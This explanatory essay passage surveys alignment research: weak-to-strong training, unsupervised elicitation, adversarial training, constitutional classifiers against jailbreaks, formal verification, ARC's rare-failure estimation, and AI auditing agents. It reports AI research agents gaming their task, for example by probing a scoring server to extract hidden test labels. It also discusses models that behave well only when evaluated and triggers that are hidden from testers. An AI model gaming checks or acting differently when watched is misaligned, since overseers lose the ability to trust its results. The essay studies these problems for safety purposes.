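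A newer training method also worked less well when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved much more with a supervisor of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. Stronger students gained more in the same experiments, so student capability helps as long as the supervisor isn't too far behind.

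### When disagreement means improvement

A theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ties the student's gain to how far it departs from its teacher's labels. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth, and call the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels the misfit. Under their assumptions,

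$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

For example, suppose a dataset lists the same 50-minute bus journey under two names. The weak teacher treats them as different journeys and labels one 40 minutes and the other 80. The student identifies them as the same journey, so it has to give both the same number, and the closest it can get to the labels is 60.

- The teacher's error is $(10^2 + 30^2)/2 = 500$.
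- The misfit is $(20^2 + 20^2)/2 = 400$.
- The student's error is $10^2 = 100$, exactly the difference between the two.

The student improved because it couldn't reproduce the part of the teacher's error that came from treating one journey as two. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student's possible predictions form a region, and training picks the point in it nearest to the teacher's labels. If the region is convex (it contains every blend of any two of its points) and contains the truth, the lines from that point to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. So the teacher is further from the truth than the student is, by at least the misfit.

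The same example shows how the gain can disappear. If the teacher labels both journeys 80 minutes, the student can match the labels exactly. The misfit is then zero, and the student is as wrong as the teacher. A student flexible enough to reproduce every human error would gain nothing if it was trained until it fitted the labels exactly.

The student may also be wrong. Suppose the two names refer to different journeys of 40 and 80 minutes, but the student treats them as one. It again answers 60 and 60, with the same misfit of 400, but this time the teacher was right and the student's answers are less accurate. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the student can't give the correct answers. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from the labels and the student's answers alone.

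Convexity holds if the developer trains only the last, linear layer of a network, but generally not if the whole network changes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification. For students outside a convex class they considered blends of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) expresses the general situation as

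$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon),$$

so disagreement guarantees an improvement only if it is larger than the leftover term $\epsilon$.

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) also confirms in theory that fitting the labels too well is dangerous, because a student that overfits unlimited weak labels ends up performing like its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher has to be good at the task and that its confidence has to match how often it is right. People judging accelerator designs would probably fail both conditions.

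### Doing without the supervisor's labels

If labels only point to something the student already knows, it may be possible to leave them out. This is unsupervised elicitation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label examples itself by searching for a set of labels that fit together. They score a set of labels as

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I.$$

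The sum is high if the model can predict the label $y_i$ of each example $x_i$ from all the other labelled examples. $I$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I$. Without $I$, the model could score well by giving every example the same label.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, fixes any contradictions and keeps changes that raise the score. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a bad start. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

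The method nearly matched training on correct labels on two tasks, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% for judging solutions to mathematics problems and 90.9% against 92.0% for recognising common misconceptions. It reached 68.0% for judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels. The most relevant test was a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% without labels, almost the same as with correct ones.

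Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant this way from the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4. On average it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they show that the assistant met an existing standard but not that it exceeded what people can judge.

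The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Some of what a developer actually wants may not stand out to the model either. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to check whether the model interprets its instructions as intended.

### Coherent labels for the wrong concept

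Labels can also be consistent with one another because they all track something other than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks don't reveal this problem, and built harder datasets to test for it. They tried several unsupervised methods, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained the probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to harder material.

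In some datasets, another feature stood out more than truth. One dataset contained politicians' claims and other public statements, each with a factual rating and a political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. In another dataset, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random.

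Other datasets had very uneven labels. In one set of computer commands, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as one would expect of real data on sabotage. The last challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions.

No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors, or combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, helped only partly. The tests used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which gave verdicts without writing out their reasoning, so newer models may do better. But larger models also represent more concepts, including what people would believe.

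Debate may not be an independent check on this. Burns and colleagues expected debate and weak-to-strong training to complement each other, since debate can improve the labels and generalisation can make better use of them. But *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses debate, repeated self-labelling and Wen and colleagues' method as related ways of finding the set of answers to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. To the extent that debate works this way, a debate between copies of the student will favour whatever already seems coherent to the student. A judge can bring in outside information, but only about facts the judge can look up.

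### Transferring a lesson instead of labels

A weak model can also pass on what it learned from training without passing on its opinions. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, first train a small model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They then compare the small model before and after that training. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the change is

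$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the small model gives to the response. If training doubled that probability, $\Delta$ is about 0.69, and if training halved it, −0.69. The strong student writes its own responses, and $\Delta$ serves as its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

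The subtraction matters when the student is already better than its teacher. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% and its trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%, while rewarding the student with $\Delta$ raised its score to 63.1%.

The transfer took about four hours on eight graphics processors. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model and about 320 hours for the larger one. So the transfer used less than 1% as much computing as the small model's training. A developer could also reuse that training for several larger students.

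This makes a training signal easier to reuse, but the signal still comes from problems with known answers. Developers might be able to train a small model to be honest where people can check it, then transfer the change to a larger model, but these experiments tested only mathematics. The reward also becomes unreliable when the student writes text to which both versions of the small model assign a very low probability. Because they had the correct answers, Feng and colleagues could see that a higher reward sometimes went with lower accuracy, and that the best settings varied between pairs of models.

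### AI agents that search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 experiment in which Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of the gap on a similar task.

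Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. One method borrowed from debate by training the student to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different starting direction, then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combines weak labels with coherence. It searches the student's activations for a direction that separates contradictory claims, then gives more weight to weak labels that agree with that direction. Next it adjusts the student to confidently prefer the same answer from a pair, whichever comes first. People could still understand all of the agents' methods, though Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that to change if the agents are rewarded only for results.

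How well the methods transferred matters more than the 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports this for two of them. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The next best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code, where it relied on guesses that the student wasn't good enough to make.

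A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems produced a gain of half a point, which could easily be chance. According to Anthropic's article, the trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it used one that had scored 0.78. If the technical account is right, nobody has yet reported trying the best method at that scale. The researchers suspect they didn't get a clear enough signal from the larger model, and they don't see the result as a fundamental limit.

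The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some extracted hidden test labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

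If developers had to repeat the search for every new model, its $18,000 cost would be a trivial share of the budget, and even a much larger bill might be acceptable. But the agents could improve their methods only because a server scored their predictions against the correct answers, which no server could do on the accelerator.

### Knowing whether it worked

Burns and colleagues list signs of success that a developer could look for without knowing the answers. The student should disagree with its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, the concept it learned should come naturally to it, and its answers should be consistent with one another. Each sign would be evidence that the student isn't just a bad copy of its supervisor, but none establishes that its answers are true. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, political leaning came more naturally to the models than factual accuracy did. The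 bus journeys show that a student can disagree with its supervisor just as much when it is making an error as when it is correcting one.

A developer could instead measure recovery on tasks with known answers and extrapolate, but choosing the tasks is difficult. In the 2023 experiments, a larger student recovered more of the gap on language benchmarks and less on chess, so a developer who tested only one would have mispredicted the other. Testing on unfamiliar data can also fail to expose a flawed method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also did well on harder test questions meant to catch them.

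*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes a more realistic test. Researchers would train models with different imperfect signals, then test them on research problems that people solved only after the models' training data ends. The researchers would know the solutions, but the models couldn't have read them. Older and weaker models would allow more test problems, because more research has finished since their training data ends. In physics, for example, a model with old training data could judge proposals for machines that people have since built. This would test whether a training signal generalises to real research, but only to research that people could complete and check.

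Burns and colleagues think that good benchmark results will never be enough for high-stakes uses, and that developers also need to understand when and why the generalisation works. This doesn't necessarily conflict with opacity-tolerance, because people can rely on a well-tested theory of how training generalises without following the student's reasons for any particular answer, just as the mathematician relies on her proof checker. But the proof checker works the same way on every proof, whereas a theory of generalisation might hold for every model tested so far and fail for one that can distinguish the questions people can check from those they can't.

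## Protection against rare failures and its price

Even a perfectly accurate training signal can correct only behaviour that occurs in training. Suppose an AI system that runs the accelerator does well in every training exercise, but would shut off the cooling if two particular sensors failed in the same second. If they never fail together in training, the system never gets a low score for shutting off the cooling, so training does not remove the flaw. The system's average score is excellent whether the cause is an accidental gap in what it learned or a tendency to behave well only in situations that look like tests.

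A developer could add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the score. But *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this gives only an average-case guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds once the inputs in real use differ from those in training.

Good average performance is often enough. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic, from high-stakes ones, where developers have to avoid even the worst case. Christiano thinks worst-case performance is one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with today's kind of machine learning might prove impossible. He focuses on malign failures, in which a system uses its abilities to do harm, and sets aside benign ones, in which it is merely incompetent. He sees three approaches: searching for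 failures and training on them, proving that they can't occur, or looking inside the model.

### What testing can rule out

The simplest protection is to test the system on many inputs before using it. If it fails on a random input with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with $n$ clean tests, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

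$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand tests without a failure therefore show only that the system fails less than about once in 330 uses. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million such tests. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that estimating the frequency of a behaviour with probability $p$ may take on the order of $1/p$ samples.

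Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on how often people use the system. If they will use it $N$ times and the developer wants to be 95% sure that the expected number of failures is below one, $p$ has to be below $1/N$. Showing this takes $3N$ tests without a failure, which is three times the computing of all real use. Showing that the expected number is below 0.01 takes 300 times as much computing as real use. These ratios stay the same as $N$ grows, so this kind of testing can't meet Christiano's standard of a share that falls towards zero.

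The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises each failure, that the tests resemble real use, and that the system behaves the same way in both. The last assumption is already doubtful. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and returned to lead it in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are fully aware when someone is evaluating them. A system with the goal of wide deployment would act aligned in every evaluation, so three million tests without a failure would not show how it behaves in real use.

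### Searching for failures

Adversarial training replaces random tests with a deliberate search:

1. An adversary, which can be a person, an AI system or both, looks for inputs that make the model fail.
2. An overseer confirms that each case really is a failure.
3. The developer trains the model on these cases with the correct behaviour as the target.
4. The adversary searches again, now against the improved model.

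Ziegler and colleagues tried this on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which somebody got hurt. People tried to write examples that the classifier would wrongly accept, sometimes using a software tool. After adversarial training, they needed about twice as long to find one. The classifier performed no worse on ordinary inputs, and the researchers could make it very cautious without making the stories noticeably worse.

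So the method reduced ordinary performance only slightly here, but it also added little robustness. It doubled the search time, which is a modest gain for a method that is supposed to prevent catastrophes altogether. The task was also easy to oversee, since anyone can tell whether a character gets hurt.

Most of the computing goes into searching for failures. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. The 20th then takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, so a thousand times more computing finds only about ten more failures. Meanwhile, the system will encounter situations that no adversary came up with.

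Greater ability doesn't prevent rare failures by itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points to game-playing systems that are far better than any person but still lose to opponents that look for their weaknesses. A system's worst-case performance can evidently be far below its average.

Adversarial training doesn't require people to understand the model, but the overseer has to recognise a failure and the adversary has to produce the input that triggers it. The second condition can be impossible to meet. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the two factors of the 600-digit number in Barnes's debate example. An adversary couldn't produce that input but could easily describe it. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to give such a description, which makes its job much easier. But the overseer then has to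 work out how the model would respond, so somebody or something has to analyse the model's internals.

### Filtering out dangers that people can describe

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a safety classifier, which reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Developers use classifiers mainly against jailbreaks, inputs that people design to get past a model's safety training. Ordinary users hardly ever type jailbreaks, so a developer would learn little about them from a random sample of traffic.

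Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of classifiers for requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The system starts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The constitution permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to generate many example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these and on harmless requests.

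In tests of a prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Anthropic then built a cheaper version, partly by basing the classifiers on a smaller model. These classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. In a public trial with 339 participants, one person found a universal jailbreak.

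*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the added computing. The table compares four designs. The computing column shows each design's added computing, with the 2025 design set to 100, and the last column counts the serious weaknesses that hired testers found.

| Design | Added computing | Real requests refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
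| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| A small classifier first, a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| A probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the saving. If every conversation goes through a check that costs $c_1$, and a fraction $f$ continues to a check that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

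$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

In the third design, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic, so average compute is $0.43\,c_2$. In the final design, a linear probe does the first check. It adds almost no compute because it takes a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls to about $0.055\,c_2$, an eighth of the previous figure.

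Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the resulting overhead at roughly 1% of running costs. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 87% figure is generous, because in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, their version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of harmless requests, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. Still, refusing one harmless request in 2,000 is a small drawback.

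The evidence that protection improved is weaker than the evidence that it got cheaper. One failure in $n$ random tests gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about $4.7/n$. For one weakness in 198,000 attempts, that is 0.024 per thousand, which is above the 0.019 per thousand measured for the old design. This is only a rough guide, because the testers' attempts weren't random or independent. The better evidence is that the probe and a classifier together did better on stored jailbreak attempts than either alone. Their errors were also less alike than those of two separate classifiers, which is useful in a second overseer.

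People don't have to interpret the activations for this to work, but they do have to specify in advance what is dangerous. They can do that for weapons, but no constitution could list the hidden flaw in an accelerator design, because nobody knows what it is. Developers might train a probe on artificial examples of a model sabotaging its work, although Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* warns of a substantial risk that such monitors fail when real cases differ from the artificial ones.

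### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification means proving that a network has some property for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. As with a proof checker in mathematics, people only have to understand the specification, which states exactly what the proof establishes.

For many dangers, no such statement exists. A developer can specify that the accelerator's controller never raises a current above some limit, but not that a design will do no harm. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification. The proof would then show that the fast model never gives an output that the slow one would classify as catastrophic. The slow model could use a lot of compute, since it wouldn't have to run in normal use. For catastrophic outputs, this would remove the difference that distillation can leave between a fast model and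 the team it copies. The slow model would still have to be trusted, because the proof only rules out outputs that it would classify as catastrophic.

The method may also require too much computation. One objection is that a worst-case guarantee could take orders of magnitude more queries to the model and the specification than training did, and that this ratio grows as the environment gets more complex. Christiano isn't convinced this is true in general. Keeping a current below a limit is easy for almost any controller, while steering the beam well may take most of the network's capacity. If the property is that much easier to satisfy than the task is to perform, proving it might add little computation. Neither side had measurements to settle the question.

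### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research usually aims to show people what a network is computing. Christiano gives a reason to expect interpretability to work better for malign failures than for benign ones. A malign failure takes intelligence, and the network acquired its intelligence by doing useful work in training, so the part that would plan the harm is probably already active on ordinary inputs, where researchers can study it.

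But if researchers train away every problem they find with these tools, the remaining problems may be ones they can't detect. Christiano would use the tools this way only if he had great faith in them. Otherwise, he would treat finding one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project. The people inspecting a model will also probably be unable to understand it if it is much smarter than they are, though he hopes amplification can keep them ahead of it. A method that relies on this kind of inspection is therefore not opacity-tolerant, and possibly not scalable.

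ARC wants to use the internals without anyone having to read them. It starts from a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a model predicts that a certain plan will make all the accelerator's instrument readings look perfect. The model's activations may contain information about whether the machine will be working or the plan will have corrupted the instruments. A developer could train a second network, a reporter, to read those activations and answer whether the machine is working. But as in easy-to-hard training, a reporter that passes on this information and one that predicts what people would conclude from the instruments give the same answers in cases that people can check.

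Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without a truthful reporter. In training, the instrument readings look good because the machine works. If a program has an explanation of how the model's internal calculations lead it to predict good readings, the program can check whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. If the model predicts good readings for some other reason, the program raises an alarm, even if nobody knows what that reason is.

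But an unusual reason isn't necessarily a bad one. If one plan in a million is dangerous and the detector flags one in a thousand, there are about a thousand false alarms for every real one. People could examine every flagged plan, but then the method would again depend on human labour and understanding. The developer could instead reject every flagged plan, but would probably lose some excellent designs, since the best designs are often unusual.

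### Estimating rare failures without sampling

For anomaly detection to work, something has to produce the explanations. ARC calls them heuristic explanations, and its main current use for them is to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, written in 2025, sets out how they could become part of training:

1. The developer builds a catastrophe detector $C$ that marks each output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). It might be a team of AI models that investigate at length.
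2. For a model $M$ and inputs $x$ from a distribution $D$, the probability of catastrophe is the average $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))]$.
3. While the model trains, another algorithm builds an explanation of the structure inside the model and the detector. The explanation is in a formal language and may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people.
4. An estimator calculates the probability of catastrophe from the explanation, with little or no sampling.
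5. Training adjusts the model to lower the estimate, while an adversary looks for distributions of inputs on which the estimate is high.

ARC gives a simple example of structure helping. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to establish this, while measuring each condition separately would take about three million runs in total.

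This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they have a common cause, they will occur together, and the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher. A heuristic explanation therefore doesn't prove that the estimate is right. The estimator treats parts of the network as unrelated until the explanation shows a connection between them, so an explanation that misses an important connection can give a disastrously wrong estimate.

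ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets the estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC aims only to match sampling across all networks because some functions have no useful structure, and on those the estimator can do little better than try inputs. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so ARC hopes the estimator will do far better than sampling on them.

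Finding the explanation should take about as much computing as training the network, which ARC calls an alignment tax of 100% and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". This fails the strict standard but might be tolerable, like the doubling of computation in the amplification experiments. The scheme also needs a trustworthy detector. A model smarter than the detector may find catastrophic outputs that the detector accepts, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

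### How far the estimates have got

By late 2025, ARC had methods that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems with random inputs. It had also made partial progress on networks with one hidden layer where only the final weights had been trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the fullest results so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They studied untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a basic neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

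The method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network instead of following single inputs. It starts with the mean and spread of the inputs, which are known exactly. It then uses the weights to calculate the mean of every unit in the next layer and how the units vary together, and repeats this layer by layer up to the output. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computing.

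For a network with $n$ units per layer and a target squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error and polynomial activation functions (the rules units apply to their inputs).

In experiments with 256 units per layer and a more common activation function, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the advantage in running time is smaller because minor steps in the current code take up most of the time.

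The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computing as it takes to run 5,695 samples. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling with that budget gives a worse estimate of the probability than guessing zero. Their method estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000, with a typical error below 30%. Ruling out a failure rate that low by testing takes about 1.7 million samples with no failures, or 300 times the budget.

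These results are all for random networks, which pose no danger. In a small test of training, the researchers used their estimates to teach one network to imitate another. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees weaken as soon as the weights stop being random. They think extending the method to trained networks would require separating what training put into the weights from what is still random. Earlier work studied trained language models, and *Low probability estimation*, a talk by an ARC researcher, reports that methods using the models' internals beat plain sampling there too.

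Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation takes little more compute than training the network did. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding that out within 6 to 12 months.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses the further objection that an explanation found with limited compute has to leave things out. A tendency to scheme contributes nothing to a model's performance in training, so an algorithm that looks for the reasons behind that performance may miss it. ARC has replied that its answers to such questions are much clearer in 2026 than they were in 2025, but concedes that they may not be more comforting. Christiano's argument about malign failures would help a little, since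 an explanation of the model's ordinary planning would cover the mechanisms a scheme would use. But the explanation might still miss the condition that causes the model to use those mechanisms for another purpose.

### AI agents as auditors

If people can't read a network's internals or search enough of its behaviour, they can have AI agents do it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system of agents that looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's real conversations. The agents then edit the prompt and run the model again to find out what caused the behaviour. For example, if a model recommends an odd supplier for the accelerator's magnets, an agent could remove a line about the supplier's nationality to see whether the recommendation changes.

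Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They gave some agents tools for reading the model's activations and asked them to predict how an edit would change the model's behaviour. Those agents predicted no better than agents that had only read the conversation. This is disappointing for automated interpretability, at least with the tools they tried, because such tools should be most useful for finding causes that the text doesn't reveal.

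When an auditing agent finds a failure, it can hand over the prompt, and anyone who can recognise the failure can run the prompt and check without trusting the agent. But if the agent reports no failures, people have to trust that it searched well, doesn't share the audited model's blind spots and has no reason to keep quiet. A developer needs a clean report before releasing a system, and relying on that report makes the auditor a trusted overseer.

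Developers can partly check an auditor by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many it finds. If it finds 95 of 100, that is evidence of its skill, but only on flaws that people were able to invent. Controlling the cost of an audit is easier than establishing whether to trust it, because agents can work in parallel and the developer can decide how much computing to give them.

### Whether robustness has to cost more

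Verifying that a system is robust takes work beyond making it robust. Ordinary training might produce a model that never fails badly, without any extra work, but its developer would still need three million tests without a bad failure to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

If a system misbehaves on one input in a million, and those inputs are scattered at random with nothing to set them apart, a developer who sees only outputs can't reliably find one in far fewer than a million tests, however the tests are chosen. This limit applies only to methods that ignore the weights, and Wu and colleagues got well below it on random networks.

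Protection against dangers that people can describe has become much cheaper. Anthropic's classifiers fell from nearly a quarter of running costs to about a hundredth in a year, with no sign of weaker protection. If the classifier has to grow along with the model it guards, its share of running costs will stay at about a hundredth, which misses the strict standard but is affordable for any developer.

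Robustness has therefore tended to raise costs, but nothing so far shows that it must raise them by much. No method has yet been shown to work on a large trained model against dangers that nobody can describe in advance, so it is too early to estimate what that protection would cost. ARC's figure, a doubling of the training cost, is what it hopes to achieve if its research succeeds.

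## Impossibility claims and weaker versions of the requirements

If scalability, low cost and independence from human understanding conflict, it may be possible to prove it. Three papers from 2025 claim to prove that alignment faces fundamental limits. None of them proves this conflict, though each is easy to mistake for such a proof.

### A trilemma about human feedback

In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that training on human feedback cannot be representative, tractable and robust at once. They define the three properties as follows.

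- **Representative:** the value that the reward model gives a policy (a way of behaving) is within $\varepsilon$ of the average value that people in the population would give it.
- **Tractable:** the training data and computing grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- **Robust:** with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average value stays above a set minimum when something disturbs the system, such as an attack or an unfamiliar input.

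They say that a method which is both representative and robust needs a number of operations at least proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa \cdot 2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2 n \delta}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, $n$ appears to be the size of the population, and the paper doesn't define $\kappa$. The factor $2^d$ makes sense if knowing people's preferences in one situation doesn't help predict their preferences in any other. In that case, with 50 yes-or-no facts about a situation, a developer would have to ask about $2^{50}$ combinations. But real preferences have a lot of structure, so someone who dislikes rudeness on Monday will probably dislike it on Tuesday.

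Sahoo and colleagues call this a proof, but they give only an informal statement and sketches of the reasoning. Their definitions are also easier to meet than the paper suggests. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average value of any one policy to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence, whether the population is a town or the whole world. The formula for robustness requires protection only with high probability over random disturbances, although the text describes it as protection in the worst case. For $\delta = 0.001$, about 3,000 random tests without a bad result would establish that with the same confidence.

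Oddly, the formula makes the task look easier for a larger population, because $n$ is in the denominator. With $\kappa = 1$, a million people, 50 dimensions, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, it gives about $10^{16}$ operations, which one modern graphics processor can do in under a minute. With 100 dimensions it gives about $10^{31}$, far more than any training run has used so far. Whether the task is feasible therefore depends heavily on how many dimensions matter, which nobody has measured.

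Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources required. They also acknowledge that methods such as debate may face different trade-offs, though they suspect the trade-offs would be similar. Their practical complaint that a thousand or so similar annotators can't represent the world is reasonable and doesn't depend on the theorem. *EvalSafetyGap* also contains an "Alignment Trilemma", but presents it as part of a conceptual framework, not as a theorem.

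### The difficulty of checking every input

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that it is logically impossible to achieve safe and highly capable AI through machine learning. The most solid of its five arguments is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete.

One input that makes a system do harm is a short proof that the system is unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that a system is safe. Yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP, and the hardest of them are called coNP-complete. Safety checking is coNP-complete because any logical formula about $m$ true-or-false statements can be turned into a safety check. The system to be checked reads the $m$ values, behaves well if they make the formula true and does harm otherwise, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ combinations.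 A fast way to check any system for safety would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any formula is always true, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

This worst-case result rules out a fast method that works for every system, but a developer only has to check the system it built, and can design that system to be easy to check. Similarly, nobody knows a fast test for whether an arbitrary logical formula is always true, but anyone can see that "it is raining or it is not raining" is always true.

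Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals will search for the rare cases where safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input to a given system, but it doesn't show that training will produce the systems that are hardest to check. Yao describes one such system, whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, much like the model in the previous section that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a huge number. Whether ordinary training ever produces anything similar is an open empirical question.

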